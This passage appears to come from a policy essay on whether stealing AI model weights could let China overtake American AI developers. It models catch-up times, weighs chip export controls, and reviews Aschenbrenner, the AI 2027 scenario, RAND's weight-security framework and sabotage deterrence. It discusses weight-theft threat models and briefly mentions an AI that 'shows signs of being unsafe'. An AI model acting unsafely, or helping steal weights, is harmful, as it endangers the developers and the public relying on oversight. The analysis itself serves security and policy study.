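The lower rows of the table also assume that the leader's research does not speed up. But the leader trained the stolen model, so it is using that model too, and will soon have a better one. If the next model makes the leader's research 1.2 times as fast and the stolen one does the same for the thief, the thief that can build on the model again ends the year 3.6 months behind. A thief overtakes the leader only if it gets a speed-up that the leader does not, perhaps because the leader tests its models for longer before using them.

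The assumed pace of 0.7 times the leader's may be too low. Chinese models stayed roughly the same distance behind American ones from 2023 to 2025, which suggests that they improved at close to the leader's pace, though distillation may have helped them. If the thief improved as fast as the leader, it would lose its gain after 8 months if it could only run the stolen model, but would stay level with the leader if it could build on it.

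A thief that could only run stolen models could also steal a new one every six months. It would then never be using a model more than six months old, but its own research would keep falling behind and would trail by 18.8 months after three years. It would depend on further thefts, much as some East German firms seem to have depended on the Stasi.

### How far chips would limit the thief

How much a country gains from stolen weights depends partly on how many chips it has to run them. If it has a fifth of the leader's chips, it can run about a fifth as many copies of the model. A few dozen copies may be enough to help a team of hackers or search a stolen archive, but serving millions of office workers would take far more.

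Research also slows down when chips are scarce. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A thief with as many researchers as the leader but a fifth of its compute would progress at 0.2^0.45, or 0.48, times the leader's pace. The pace of 0.7 in the worked example corresponds to 45 per cent of the leader's compute. At a pace of 0.48, a thief that builds on the stolen model would be 6.2 months behind after a year, compared with 14.2 months without the theft.

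Chips will matter more if AI takes over the work of researchers, because a company's labour will then also depend on how many copies of the AI its chips can run. A thief with a fifth of the victim's chips would also have a fifth of its labour, and its pace of research would fall to a fifth of the victim's. METR attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, on the assumption that Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute as AI made them more productive. This implies that stolen weights alone would speed up research less than METR's estimate suggests.

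Fewer chips also mean a smaller training run. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, a model trained with a fifth of the compute but the same methods would be about six months behind, or four to seven months depending on the Llama family used. That is close to the actual Chinese lag of about five months, but it doesn't prove chips explain the lag, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute each model used.

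How much compute China has is also uncertain. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. But Chinese companies have smuggled in American chips and rented others abroad. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each chip with its server and cooling, that is about a million chips, enough for some thirty training runs of 10^26 operations at once. In practice, many companies share these chips and use many of them to serve customers.

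In November 2026 BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the existing restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips since 19 November if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

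The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 H100s. Training a model with 10^26 operations on 760 H100s would take more than ten years, so the rule covers renting chips for frontier training. But 760 H100s could also hold about 15 copies of a model the size of K3, at 48 chips per copy, and each copy can answer many requests at once. A thief who wanted to run a stolen model for a small team could therefore stay below the limit.

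The rule also removed an export-control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The Trump administration had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing that category. The change makes little difference to theft, because hackers do not follow export licensing rules.

Early reports suggest that the rule will slow Chinese companies down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.AI has had to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront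 Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* calls the companies' prospects "dire". SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training models at home and running them abroad.

These reports appeared within weeks of the rule, before the 90 days had run out, and partly rely on unnamed sources. OpenAI and Anthropic also tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether they lacked chips or outputs from American models to train on.

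Chip controls could also make stolen weights more valuable to China. If Moonshot released models half as often, with the same improvement each time, its pace would halve. In the worked example, halving the thief's pace to 0.35 increases the time its own research needs to catch up with the stolen model from 11 months to 23. Controls would limit how many copies of the stolen model the thief could run, but that model would stay better than anything the thief could make itself for longer.

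### The case that theft could decide the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early argument for this view in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought security at American AI companies was so poor that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that these secrets could be worth a tenfold increase in compute or more. At a sixfold improvement each year, about 15 months of progress adds up to a factor of ten, so his figure is plausible for a thief that far behind. The 24 months ended in June 2026, and there is no public sign of a leak on that scale. The best Chinese model was still about five months behind in July. However, a successful theft might remain secret, and China might have been further behind without one.

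Aschenbrenner most feared that China would steal the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself, just as the United States began to use it. Theft at that moment would be worth far more than in 2024, as the lower rows of the table show. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, and four co-authors, describes such a theft. In it, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute and steals a model that greatly speeds up research. Months later, China is still about two months behind, because the American company also has the model and has improved on it. The theft mainly keeps the race close, which makes American officials reluctant to slow down when their AI shows signs of being unsafe.

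The Soviet atomic bomb is the best historical support for this position, because even the two years or so that spies saved mattered when only one other country had the bomb. But the spies could not supply uranium or reactors, and someone who stole AI weights would likewise still need to get chips.

A thief can make an exact copy of AI weights in the time it takes to download them, so the slow Soviet copying of IBM's computers is a poor guide to the effects of stealing weights. Stolen methods are more like the IBM designs, because the thief has to build something with them while the leader keeps advancing, but that would probably take months rather than years.

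### The case for chips and diffusion

Anthropic's *2028* paper treats chips as the main constraint on China. It argues that Chinese companies have stayed close behind by evading export controls and by copying American models through distillation, which it calls "systematic industrial espionage". Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stops both. The paper cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI companies. Anthropic does not accept that better methods could make up for this gap, because companies need compute to discover them.

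Jinhua's collapse and CXMT's success with machines it could still buy both support the claim that secrets are of little use to a company without equipment. But in other cases foreign restrictions gave China a stronger reason to develop its own technology. The team in Shenzhen built its EUV prototype after export controls had kept ASML's machines out of the country. China was still years from producing chips with it, so controls could work until 2028, the date Anthropic has in mind, and fail later.

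Jeffrey Ding rejects the idea that the next two years will decide the competition. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argued that a country gains most from technologies such as electricity by spreading them through its whole economy, and that this takes decades. Germany led the world in chemical science in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by using basic chemical processes in many industries. Ding thinks China is weak at spreading technology this way. It has large cloud-computing companies, for example, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

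If Ding is right, stolen weights would add little to China's national power in the short run, because China cannot fully use the models it already has. Its factories can choose among Chinese models that are only months behind the best, and few factories would produce much more with a slightly better model.

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), reviewing the book in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, found much of the history convincing but objected that the theory is hard to apply in advance, since nobody can be sure which new technologies will turn out to be like electricity. They also raised the possibility that AI is a special case because it could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. China's success in mass-producing solar panels and batteries is another problem for Ding's view of China, although that success came within particular industries and his theory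 concerns the whole economy.

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who disagreed with the Gillis, also doubts that a laboratory breakthrough is enough. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, he said that governments have often been slow to adopt new military technology. He worried that American companies might lead in AI while the American government failed to use it, and that China might develop the technology later but adopt it faster. In that case, theft would help China more than Ding expects.

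Some military uses of AI do spread quickly. In the same interview, Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, described how Ukrainian forces had begun using software that guides a drone through the last few hundred metres of an attack, where jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. Average pilots hit their target 15 to 20 per cent of the time without it and more than 80 per cent with it, after about half an hour of training. This narrow software runs on a drone the army already has, whereas a general model has to fit into a large bureaucracy. Hacking is similar to the drone case because a few skilled people could use a stolen model immediately. Ding's argument is therefore much stronger for economic growth than for intelligence work.

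### Securing the weights, or sabotaging the rival

The American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. In it, Sella Nevo and colleagues argued that weights deserve special protection because they are the product of everything a company has spent on compute, data and research, but did not predict who would win the AI race. They described 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security. They judged that no company could yet reach the highest level, which would withstand the best hackers of the most capable states, and that it would take years to develop.

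The record of Chinese hacking supports RAND's pessimism, since intruders stayed in the networks of OPM and APT1's victims for so long. However, a company can make theft less valuable by slowing it down. At the average speed of APT1's largest theft, copying a model the size of K3 would take more than four months. By then, a thief that was 8 months behind would have lost about a third of its gain, because its own research would have advanced by three months. Securing the weights would not protect the methods, because researchers would still remember what worked. CXMT obtained Samsung's process largely by hiring people.

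*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that this threat would deter everyone from trying. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Spies would then be useful mainly for watching a rival's progress and finding its weak points, not for catching up. The three also want to keep chips and weights away from terrorists.

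Horowitz thought a more extreme step, a surprise military attack on a rival's AI project, was very unlikely. The attacker would have to believe that the race has a single finish line, that coming second is worthless, and that it knows when and where to strike. The early Cold War gives some support to his view. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years and did not attack the Soviet programme. It also had a poor idea of how far the programme had got. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.
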